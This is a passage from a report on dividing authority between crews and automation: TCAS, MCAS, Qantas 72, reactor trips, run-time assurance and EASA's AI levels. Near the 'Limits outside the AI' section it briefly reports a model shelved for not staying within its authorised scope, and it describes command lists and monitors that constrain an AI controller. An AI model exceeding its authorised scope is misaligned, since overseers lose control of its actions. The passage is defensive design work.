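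Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, and both may leave out recent saves. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions, but this is a claim about capability rather than a record of results. The saves are fairly convincing evidence, because a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly crash. They would be more convincing alongside a count of needless activations. The US Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

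Civil aviation has a similar but slower system, Garmin's Autoland, which can land a light aircraft when the pilot stops responding. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency. This was in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and, according to the owner's statement in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, were ready to take back control if the system malfunctioned. Autoland landed the aircraft safely. This is encouraging, but we can learn little about the system's reliability from one landing with two conscious pilots watching.

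### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners usually issues instructions for the pilots to carry out, rather than moving the controls itself. Its authority comes from a rule that these instructions take precedence over an air traffic controller's.

TCAS queries the transponders (radio devices that report altitude) of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until the closest approach. At cruising altitude, it gives a traffic warning about 48 seconds before that point and a "resolution advisory", such as "climb" or "descend", at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units first exchange data so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Designers assume that pilots will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

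On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided about 35 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

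German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization then tightened them. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path.

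The case for this ranking rests on consistency as well as speed. The controller's radar picture was several seconds old, but his instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Any rule that both crews followed would have been better than a mixture, and TCAS is the better one to follow because it updates faster and coordinates the two aircraft directly.

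The pilot may still disregard the instruction if following it would be dangerous, and stall and ground-proximity warnings take priority over it. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, so the absence of an alert doesn't prove that no other aircraft is nearby.

### Reactor trips

Nuclear engineers have given machines this kind of authority for decades. A reactor protection system compares readings such as neutron level, coolant pressure and temperature with fixed limits. Many plants measure each of these with four separate channels and require two to agree before a trip (an emergency shutdown), so one faulty instrument can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

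When two channels exceed a limit, circuit breakers cut the power to the mechanisms holding up the control rods. In a pressurised-water reactor, the rods then fall into the core under gravity and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. This automatic trip doesn't need approval from anyone in the control room. Operators can also trip the reactor themselves at any time, but an automatic trip is designed to run to completion once it has begun.

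Operators get authority back as the time pressure eases. Designers in several countries assume that no operator will do anything useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident, so the automatic systems must keep the plant safe during that time. In the time budget, this assumption amounts to a very generous value for h.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically, and emergency cooling later started automatically too. The operators misread the water level and cut the cooling back, and the core partly melted. Supporters of automated authority can fairly cite this case, because people overrode a correct automatic action. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, however, the breakers failed to open on an automatic signal, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand less than a minute later. Together, the cases support the asymmetry in NASA's abort rules, which leave people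 freer to start a protective action than to stop one.

A reactor shutdown is also unusually easy to hand over to automation. A needless trip costs money and causes some wear on the plant, but it leaves the reactor in a much safer condition, whereas few actions in an aircraft are as safe to take by mistake.

### When the machine acts on false data

The time budget shows when waiting for a person is dangerous, but not whether the machine is right. For that, let q be the probability that a trigger reflects a real danger, H the harm that acting would prevent, and F the harm that a needless action would cause. Acting without consent makes sense only if

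q × H > (1 − q) × F.

Suppose a needless launch abort has a 1 in 100 chance of killing the crew and a missed explosion certainly kills them. Counting only lives, aborting is worthwhile if the probability of an explosion is above about 1 percent, so the software can act on rather weak evidence. If a false activation is as deadly as the danger, the trigger has to be right more than half the time. If the benefit is small and a false activation is deadly, it has to be right almost always.

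Critics of giving automation authority point out that designers can badly misjudge q and F. Qantas flight 72 is a clear example. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values, including brief spikes in the angle-of-attack data. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched sharply nose-down.

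The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but according to the ATSB, his inputs did not affect the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. It fell 690 feet before he brought it back up. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and this time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The crew diverted and landed safely at Learmonth in Western Australia.

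The A330 had three sources of data, so a single faulty one should not have been able to do this. For most measurements the computers took the middle of the three values, which excludes one wild reading. For the angle of attack, because of where the sensors sat on the fuselage, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and kept the third for checking. The sequence that defeated the checks, as the ATSB reconstructed it, was:

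1. A spike from sensor 1 differed sharply from the middle value. The computer ignored the new readings and used the last good value, 2.3 degrees, for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended in under a second, so the computer did not reject the faulty unit permanently.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computer accepted the next readings without comparing them again. Another spike of 50.6 degrees happened to be present at that moment.
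4. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26 degrees, far above the stall limit. Two protective functions together ordered 10 degrees of nose-down elevator.

Engineers had introduced this gap in the early 1990s, when they redesigned the calculation to fix a problem found in flight testing. Neither Airbus nor the data unit's manufacturer had identified the pattern of repeated spikes in its safety analysis. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold and changed the checks.

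The system met its safety target. The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister the A340, a rate acceptable for an event that regulators class as "hazardous" but not "catastrophic". The software's authority was also limited near the ground, so the same spikes would have done much less there. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the reading had exceeded the limit for two seconds, and the other function didn't work at low speed or with the landing gear down.

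But when a machine has to act faster than a person can respond, a person can't undo its mistakes in time either. The captain of flight 72 responded at once, but an override switch would hardly have helped him, because most of the harm came within two seconds. None of the messages he had seen beforehand suggested a problem with the flight controls. When a machine has to act this quickly, its design has to protect against false data.

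### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and in both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false angle-of-attack reading.

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to meet handling regulations, according to the US aviation regulator's review (FAA, 2020). The MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward than on earlier 737s. In a few unusual conditions, such as close to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

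Three features made it dangerous:

- **A single sensor.** The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repairer had miscalibrated the replacement sensor.
- **Enlarged authority.** During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, as Bellamy (2019) reports from the Indonesian investigation.
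- **Repeated activation.** If the pilot countered MCAS with the electric trim switch and then released it, the software reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a further amount regardless of where it already was. After several commands, the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators alone.

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a milder category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It therefore did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing also followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds.

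The safety case therefore reversed the roles in the time budget, making the pilots the backup for the machine and setting h at three seconds. According to the Indonesian findings quoted by AirInsight, the real crew took longer because they reacted to the growing force on the control column, not to MCAS itself, and naturally pulled back before they thought of using the trim switches. They also had to deal with several alarms and calls from air traffic control.

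The pilots did have an override, a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had used them successfully but didn't fully record the problem in the logs. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the investigators' finding that this left the next crew without the information. The earlier crew's success was poor evidence that the next crew would find the switches in time.

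### How the 2020 redesign limited MCAS

Boeing kept MCAS but greatly reduced what it could do. The FAA approved three main changes to its authority.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One sensor could trigger it | It cannot use a reading that differs from the other sensor's by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | It could activate again after each use of the trim switch | It activates once per high-angle event, and again only after the angle has returned to a low value |
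| Total movement | Each command added to the last, without regard to the stabiliser's position | It stops at a position that leaves the pilot enough elevator to control the aircraft with the column alone |

Suppose one sensor reads 20 degrees too high just after take-off, as the flaps come up. In the original design, MCAS pushes the nose down, the pilot trims it back up, and the cycle starts again after five seconds. In the new design, the 20-degree disagreement blocks MCAS, and the pilots get a message that the sensors disagree.

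If both sensors are wrong by about the same amount, the comparison doesn't detect the error and MCAS activates. But it activates only once, and it stops while the pilot can still raise the nose by pulling on the column, so the crew don't have to diagnose the fault or find the cutout switches within three seconds.

In the inequality for false data, comparing the sensors raises q, and the other two changes reduce F. Those two are more valuable against surprises because they work even when the data is wrong in a way the designers didn't foresee. A separate monitor also compares the flight computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands, whichever function produces them. The FAA's general requirement was that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

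Two sensors are enough here only because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. When the two readings disagree, the software can't tell which is right, so it has to switch MCAS off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describes MCAS as good to have but not necessary for flight, although the FAA notes that the MAX would not meet its regulations without it. A launch-abort system can't switch itself off when its sensors disagree, so it needs a third or fourth source to determine which reading is right.

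### What defenders of automated authority conclude

Defenders conclude from Qantas 72 and MCAS that Airbus and Boeing gave software more authority than its data could support, not that the pilot should always have the last word. Leeham News stresses that only small changes to MCAS were needed to make a false activation harmless, and defenders can reasonably take this as evidence that the particular design was at fault.

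Defenders can also point out that MCAS never fitted their argument. Its task was not urgent and its benefit was modest, yet a false activation could destroy the aircraft. Auto GCAS, by contrast, acts only when the pilot is about to die, and a needless activation would usually be a brief climb. A defender could therefore consistently reject the original MCAS and want Auto GCAS on every fighter.

I think this is right about MCAS but a little too comfortable about Qantas 72.

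The A330's stall protection served a serious purpose, used three data sources and had undergone a long safety analysis, but a false activation still injured more than a hundred people. Airbus could fix the flaw only after learning that it existed. Defenders can reply that preventing stalls is worth one such accident in 28 million flight hours. They are probably correct, although nobody can count how many stalls the system has prevented.

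The remaining disagreement with supporters of crew authority is about failures no one has foreseen. A cap on the machine's authority protects the crew against many of these, because the pilot can counter a wrong action whatever caused it. But a cap works only where a small action is enough. An escape motor cannot fire halfway, and a fighter diving at the ground needs the full pull-up. In those cases, designers have to accept some risk that the system will activate falsely or too late.

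## The case for dividing authority by task and situation

An astronaut might let software shut a valve during a fast leak but want the final say on whether to cancel an engine burn. People who favour dividing authority think these preferences are compatible. They think designers should decide before launch whether the crew or the software has authority over each function, in each phase of flight and after each foreseeable failure, rather than give either one authority for the whole mission.

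Engineers call the division of tasks between people and machines function allocation. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes three ways designers traditionally did it. Some gave each function to whichever was better at it, person or machine. Others automated everything they could and left the rest to people, or decided based on cost. The allocation was permanent in all three cases.

A person who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may do worse than it after ten hours, so Inagaki argues that designers must decide who does what and when. Airline pilots already work this way. They usually control both direction and vertical path at take-off, may hand the vertical path to the automation during the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent and landing.

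### Filling in the table

NASA engineers developed a method for setting how much autonomy a spacecraft should have while designing flight-management software for the Orbital Space Plane, a crew vehicle that the agency later cancelled. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski complained that developers kept asking how clever a system was instead of how much each of its functions should do alone. Their eight-level scale defines each level separately for observing, orienting (working out what the data mean), deciding and acting. At level 3, the computer needs the crew's approval to act. At level 4, it acts unless they veto it within a preset time. At level 6, it acts, informs them and lets them override it afterwards, and at level 8 they cannot intervene.

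Take a cabin leak on a small ship, where closing one valve would seal off the leaking line at the cost of some ventilation. A designer might fill in the table like this:

| Step | Slow leak, crew awake | Fast leak, or no response to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the pressure drop | Software ranks the readings; the crew can see all of them | The same |
| Diagnose the cause | Software suggests a cause; the crew check it against the readings | Software, if two independent sensors agree |
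| Decide what to do | Crew | Software, by a rule written before launch |
| Close the valve | Software, after the crew approve (level 3) | Software, at once, then informs the crew (level 6) |
| Reopen the valve | Crew only | Crew only; software may not close it again without their approval |

The time budget sets the boundary between the columns. If the crew need five minutes to check the sensors, the software should act alone only when the cabin won't stay safe that long. The designer can therefore express the boundary as a rate of pressure loss, which the software can measure. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, similarly recommend that teams using search-and-rescue robots specify before a mission the conditions that change a robot's level of autonomy, especially if the robot will trigger the change itself.

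The row on reopening prevents the software from repeating an action that the crew has just reversed, as MCAS did with its pilots. A hatch would need its own row. Closing it might also stop the leak, but it could trap an astronaut on the wrong side, so a designer would probably leave that decision to the crew even when the leak is fast.

How much authority a computer has to close a valve can affect both response time and the operator's workload. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency procedure for shutting off the coolant flow in a pipe at a nuclear plant. They compared three levels on the ten-point scale of automation: level 5 (the computer acts on approval), level 6 (it acts unless vetoed) and level 7 (it acts, then informs the operator). Level 6 had the shortest average completion time, and level 7 had the lowest mental workload. These were computer simulations with no real operators,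 so the ranking depends on how reliable the researchers assumed people and machines to be. Still, a designer has to know whether time or workload matters more. Time matters more when a leak is fast, but workload may matter more if the leak is slow and the crew is in the middle of a docking.

Proud and colleagues chose their levels with a questionnaire modelled on the Cooper-Harper ratings for aircraft handling. The first version combined all the answers into one level, which they came to see as a flaw. If operators don't trust a function, its efficiency doesn't matter, and a function they trust completely may still cost more to automate than it saves. They therefore found one level for trust and another for cost and benefit. A cautious designer would build to the lower of the two. NASA later developed the method into a tool called FLOAAT, which *Methodology for prototyping increased levels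 of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* applies to the Crew Exploration Vehicle, the capsule that became Orion.

### Inagaki's rejected take-off

Inagaki's own example is an engine failure during a take-off run, where he shows mathematically that the better decision-maker can change within seconds.

Before each take-off, the pilots calculate a decision speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. They should stop if an engine fails below V1 and continue if it fails above V1, because by then the aircraft can climb on its remaining power but may be unable to stop on the runway. The rule is simple, but the pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and pull back the throttles. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure.

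Inagaki compared the expected loss, given that an alert has sounded, when the pilot decides and when the computer does. A stripped-down version shows why the answer depends on speed. Let w be the chance that the alert is wrong and N the cost of stopping for no reason. Let r be the chance that the pilot hesitates and stops late, and L the cost of stopping late. If the computer stops the aircraft on every alert below V1, and the pilot recognises every false alert but sometimes hesitates, the computer is the better choice when

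w × N < r × L.

Suppose 10 percent of alerts are false and the pilot hesitates 20 percent of the time. At low speed, plenty of runway is left, so the loss from a late stop might be 0.1 on a scale where the loss from a needless stop is 1. The computer's expected loss is then 0.1 and the pilot's is 0.02, so the pilot should decide. Just below V1, the loss might be 5 for a needless stop but 100 for a late one, which could take the aircraft off the end of the runway. The computer's expected loss is now 0.5 and the pilot's is 20, so the computer should decide.

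Inagaki's full model has three zones. The pilot should have authority far below V1. The computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, the choice depends on the circumstances. He concludes that the decision should be neither fully automatic nor always the pilot's.

When Inagaki and two colleagues tested an improved display, it did not by itself make decisions as accurate as shifting authority did. The idea came from his finding that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display showed directly whether to go or abort. An "Engine failure" message leaves the pilot to work that out, because it means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it.

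The proof is only as reliable as its estimates. An airline can collect records of false alerts and late stops, but a spacecraft designer will have few or none. The computer also needs the correct V1, and if a pilot has entered the wrong weight, the computer will take authority at the wrong moment.

Flight crews already divide the authority to reject a take-off. According to Albright (2019), in *Rejected Takeoff Authority*, most business-aviation departments with very experienced crews let either pilot call for a rejected take-off, and the other must then treat the decision as made. This is faster than waiting for the captain, but it can commit the aircraft to a decision that the captain thinks is wrong. Companies set the rule in advance because pilots have no time to negotiate it during the take-off roll, when the aircraft may be moving at 140 knots.

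### Consent or exception

For any row in the table where software may act, the designer must choose between management by consent, in which the software cannot act until a person approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless a person steps in.

The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. These preferences roughly match the table, although pilots are also least able to catch a mistake when time is short and workload is high.

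Consent protects a crew only if they understand what they are approving. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* describes an experiment in which 30 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried out a sound instruction incorrectly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation carried out the instruction incorrectly.

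In the leak example, the software might correctly recommend closing valve 3 but have the wrong line recorded for it. A crew who see only "Close valve 3?" will probably agree. They would be more likely to notice the error if the request showed the line on a diagram and the pressure to expect afterwards.

A different weakness of management by exception is that the supervisor must judge when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own paths and air traffic controllers would intervene only when necessary. They taught controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules and presented them with future situations. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for that evidence leaves little time to fix the problem. An astronaut with 20 seconds to veto an AI assistant's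 action faces the same dilemma with a fixed deadline.

Laboratory studies that Inagaki reviews also differ on whether a person or the computer should decide when to switch automation on. In one, people managed their resources better when they chose the moment themselves. In another, leaving the choice to the computer worked better when the workload rose suddenly. Tired people were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to. The tasks were artificial, such as tracking a target on a screen, but the finding about fatigue is worrying for a crew woken by an alarm. It supports giving the software authority to act if nobody responds, provided the action is reversible.

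### Mandates for a ship out of contact

Crews and flight controllers can adjust a division of authority by radio for as long as the link works. Before a ship passes behind the Moon, they have to finish the job. Eurasia Review calls for a precise mission authorisation in place of a general instruction to continue unless someone objects. A mandate for the leak software during a lunar blackout might contain:

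- **Purpose:** keep the cabin at a safe pressure until contact returns.
- **Permitted actions:** close any of four ventilation valves and release oxygen, but leave a protected reserve untouched.
- **Reserved decisions:** only the crew may close a hatch or cancel a burn.
- **Expiry:** the mandate ends after 60 minutes, when contact returns, or as soon as the pressure sensors disagree.

The condition about the sensors matters more than the time limit. The flight team granted the permission on the assumption that the software could measure the pressure, so the permission should end if the software no longer can. But letting the permission expire is dangerous unless it also specifies who takes over. The crew can do so if they are awake and well. Otherwise the software needs a more limited standing permission to fall back on, or nobody will have authority to close the valve.

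The limits can also be too tight. A rover that briefly loses its position, then recovers it by an approved method, can reasonably continue along its approved route. If it needed permission from Earth each time, it would waste days and might miss a rare geological event that its instruments could have recorded.

The return of the radio link can also be dangerous, because queued commands may no longer be safe. Suppose Houston queues a command to open valve 3 for a routine air exchange. While the ship is behind the Moon, the valve's line starts leaking and the software closes the valve. When contact returns, the command arrives and reopens the valve, and the leak resumes. The Bundle Protocol, an internet standard for networks with long delays, can store messages and discard those that are too old, but it can't check whether an unexpired command still suits the ship's condition.

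Eurasia Review therefore recommends reconciliation before any new command with serious consequences takes effect. The ship and the ground compare which commands the ship carried out or rejected, which permissions have expired and how the ship is now configured, then check for conflicts with the waiting commands. The ship also needs a record linking each automatic action to the rule, sensor data and software version behind it. Reconciliation takes time, so it can't apply to everything. For example, a crew in trouble shouldn't have to compare logs before using advice from Houston.

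### Limits outside the AI

A written mandate does not by itself restrict an assistant that is able to send any command. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a good reason not to rely on an assistant to limit itself.

The simplest protection is a restricted command list. The assistant sends its requests to a separate program, which passes on only the commands on the list. If "cancel burn" isn't listed, the assistant can't cancel the burn, regardless of its reasoning. Engineers can check every command on a short list, but they can't check everything a language model might do.

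Two-step commanding suits actions that the assistant may prepare but not complete. One command arms a device and a second fires it, and the device disarms itself if the second doesn't arrive in time. This protects the crew only if the second command has to come from a person, because an assistant that can send both can still fire the device on its own.

Lists work badly for commands that are safe in one situation and deadly in another, such as firing a thruster. Run-time assurance can handle them by using a simple, verified monitor to check each command from a complex controller and replace any that would breach a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) set out the theory in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The classic design, Simplex, has a main controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch between the two controllers.

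Suppose an AI controller is flying a capsule towards a space station to inspect it. Let x be the distance to the station, v the closing speed and b the strongest braking the thrusters can provide. The capsule can still stop in time if

v² ≤ 2bx.

With braking of 0.01 metres per second squared, the greatest safe speed is 1 metre per second at 50 metres and half that at 12.5 metres. The limit has to be stricter than "don't hit the station". A capsule 10 metres away and closing at 1 metre per second hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 50 metres to stop. The switch would work as follows:

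1. The capsule is 50 metres away and closing at 0.95 metres per second. The AI asks for ten seconds of forward thrust at 0.01 metres per second squared.
2. The monitor calculates that this would leave the capsule 40 metres away and closing at 1.05 metres per second.
3. The greatest safe speed at 40 metres is about 0.89, so after this command the capsule could no longer stop in time.
4. The switch rejects the command and connects the backup controller, which brakes at full strength. The capsule stops about 5 metres from the station.

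The monitor does this without any information about how the AI chose its command. Engineers can retrain or replace the AI and keep the same monitor. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller but cannot replace it entirely.

Designers must also decide when the AI gets control back. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, but the AI may immediately head back to the limit, causing control to switch back and forth. A latched switch keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as an astronaut having investigated the problem. A latched switch seems wiser if the AI has steered the spacecraft toward a collision with a space station.

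The fighter system Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance with the pilot as the main controller. Its requirements show how detailed a grant of authority can be. The system must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, or when equipment it depends on has failed, and the pilot can choose between two levels of protection or switch it off. To decide when it should take over, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, they set the earliest takeover at 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery was possible, so that the system would rarely interrupt a pilot who was about to act anyway.

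Run-time assurance needs a safe fallback. A car can stop, an aircraft can circle and a spacecraft near a station can move to a safe orbit, but a capsule cannot stop or wait during re-entry, so its backup has to be able to fly it the rest of the way down. The monitor also needs accurate data. Auto GCAS checks its inputs because a navigation failure could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

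A monitor also enforces only the limits that someone wrote. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work focused on collisions and similar dangers to the vehicle rather than on whether a command leaves the mission achievable. An AI could avoid every obstacle and still burn the propellant the crew need to get home. Designers can add a fuel reserve to the limits, as Hobbs and colleagues do in one spacecraft example. A wrong diagnosis is harder to guard against, because no simple inequality separates a good explanation of a pressure drop from a bad one.

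ASTM International's standard for run-time assurance, F3269, covers unmanned aircraft, so a spacecraft designer could borrow from it but can't claim certification under it. One design in the standard has several backups, such as one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of forbidden airspace. Two may be needed at once, so the designer has to rank them. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even if that means briefly entering forbidden airspace.

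### EASA's levels and its proposed rules

Aviation regulators are beginning to write this kind of division into their guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship to the person using them.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Leak example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Logs pressure trends for later study |
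| 1 | Assists a person | Suggests a likely cause |
| 2 | Cooperates with people and makes some decisions or takes some actions under their oversight | Closes a valve while the crew supervise |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement at the time | Manages cabin pressure alone |

These levels help a regulator decide how much evidence to ask for, but they are too coarse to replace the designer's table. Level 2 seems to cover both software that acts immediately and software that first allows time for a veto, and a crew needs to know which kind they have. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong.

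None of this is binding yet. EASA published a proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gives the comment period as three months. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In its paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA still described the first as a proposal and did not mention the second among its recent publications. The agency also issued new draft technical guidance on 3 June 2026, which extends to level 3 and to operations where the person is, in EASA's words, "remotely present, or not present".

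### Who is in control now?

A serious objection to dividing authority is that each time authority moves, someone can be wrong about who holds it. A crew that always has control, or never has it, can't make that mistake. AIN (2021) lists mode confusion and unexpected mode changes among the common automation errors behind aircraft accidents. In the survey of 206 pilots, 78.2 percent said automation had surprised them at some point.

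An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in the early 1990s after such a mix-up. The pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where their entry meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a normal approach speed, 3.3 degrees is about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended roughly four times too fast. The pilots could have worked this out from their displays but didn't. Knowing the mode is not always enough, though. At Nagoya, the crew knew that the autopilot was commanding a climb and still failed to cancel it.

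Inagaki acknowledges the problem and suggests listing every combination of what the automation is doing and what the person thinks it is doing. His example is a car's cruise control, but the method works just as well for the leak.

| | Crew think the software needs approval | Crew think the software will act alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Software needs approval** | The division works | Nobody closes the valve |
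| **Software acts alone** | The valve closes unexpectedly, and the crew may reopen it | The division works |

The designer then identifies what could cause each mismatch, such as an alarm that sounds the same in both modes. The most dangerous case here is when nobody acts, so the display should show clearly that the software is waiting, and the alarm should continue until someone responds.

The strength of the objection depends largely on what triggers the change. If authority moves when the engine starts or the ship enters a blackout, the crew can see the change coming and rehearse it. Some researchers want automation to adjust to the operator's workload, perhaps by measuring heart rate or pupil size. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues (2026) are working on an adaptive assistant for air traffic controllers, meant to keep the controllers engaged and in authority. Adaptive systems can help where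 demand varies a lot, but an astronaut can't easily predict a change that depends on her own pupils. Frequent changes can also disrupt performance, as very short cycles did in a laboratory study that switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

A spacecraft designer should therefore prefer a few visible triggers, even if a more sensitive system would assign authority slightly better at each moment. Visible triggers don't fully answer the objection, because in Inagaki's take-off model authority transfers within a second or two of V1, when the pilots have no time to read a message about it. They would have to know the arrangement from training.

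Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer, argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that designers have to coordinate the roles of people and machines, not just divide the work function by function. Her point applies to the leak table, because closing the valve changes the cabin pressure, which may set off an alarm in another row, where different rules apply. A table covering 30 functions, six phases and four kinds of failure would also have 720 entries. No crew can memorise that many, so designers have to group them under simple rules, such as "the software may close valves but never hatches".

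Even a long table assigning authority by task and situation has no entry for a failure that nobody foresaw, so its designers need a default. The crew are the natural choice when there is time to think, because the software would be applying rules written for some other failure. When there is no time, the best default is probably a backup controller that takes the ship to a safe state, if one exists.

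## Whether crews can take over in time

A crew taking over from automation has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and do the machine's job by hand. Each of the three views depends on how well crews can do this. Supporters of crew authority need crews to do it reliably, while supporters of automated authority point to cases where nobody could. Designers who divide authority need to know how long a takeover takes, because that time is h in the time budget.

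A pilot who flies well by hand may still take over badly, because the handover comes after a long stretch of watching.

### Attention, awareness and skill

The classic explanation is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include rescuing the plant when the automation fails.

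Attention fails first. Even highly motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down readings without paying attention to them.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. People who control a process by hand build this picture as they work, and it consists largely of predictions and plans rather than raw readings. According to Bainbridge, manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Someone monitoring an automated system who must act at once has a much less complete picture, and an astronaut woken by an alarm may have almost none.

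Operators' skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only monitored the system for a year may perform like a novice again. If the system then responds unexpectedly, they can't easily tell whether it has a fault or they have misjudged their own control actions. An operator who has to take over during a problem also usually needs more skill than in normal operation.

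Automation can make takeover harder by compensating for a fault until it no longer can, so Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A China Airlines Boeing 747 nearly crashed into the Pacific after one engine lost power and the autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust. The crew didn't realise how much it was correcting until the aircraft rolled over and dived.

### What the experiments found

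In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) use the 747 as an example of out-of-the-loop performance. A person is out of the loop when a computer controls the system and the person only supervises, monitors or approves its actions.

An experiment published in *Human Factors* in 1995 tested how relying on automation affects people's ability to take over. Participants chose driving routes with varying amounts of help from an expert system, from none to full automation. When the system failed and they had to choose alone, those who had been relying on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that these participants had been taking in information passively instead of using it to make decisions. If so, showing the crew everything on a display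 won't be enough to keep them ready to take over.

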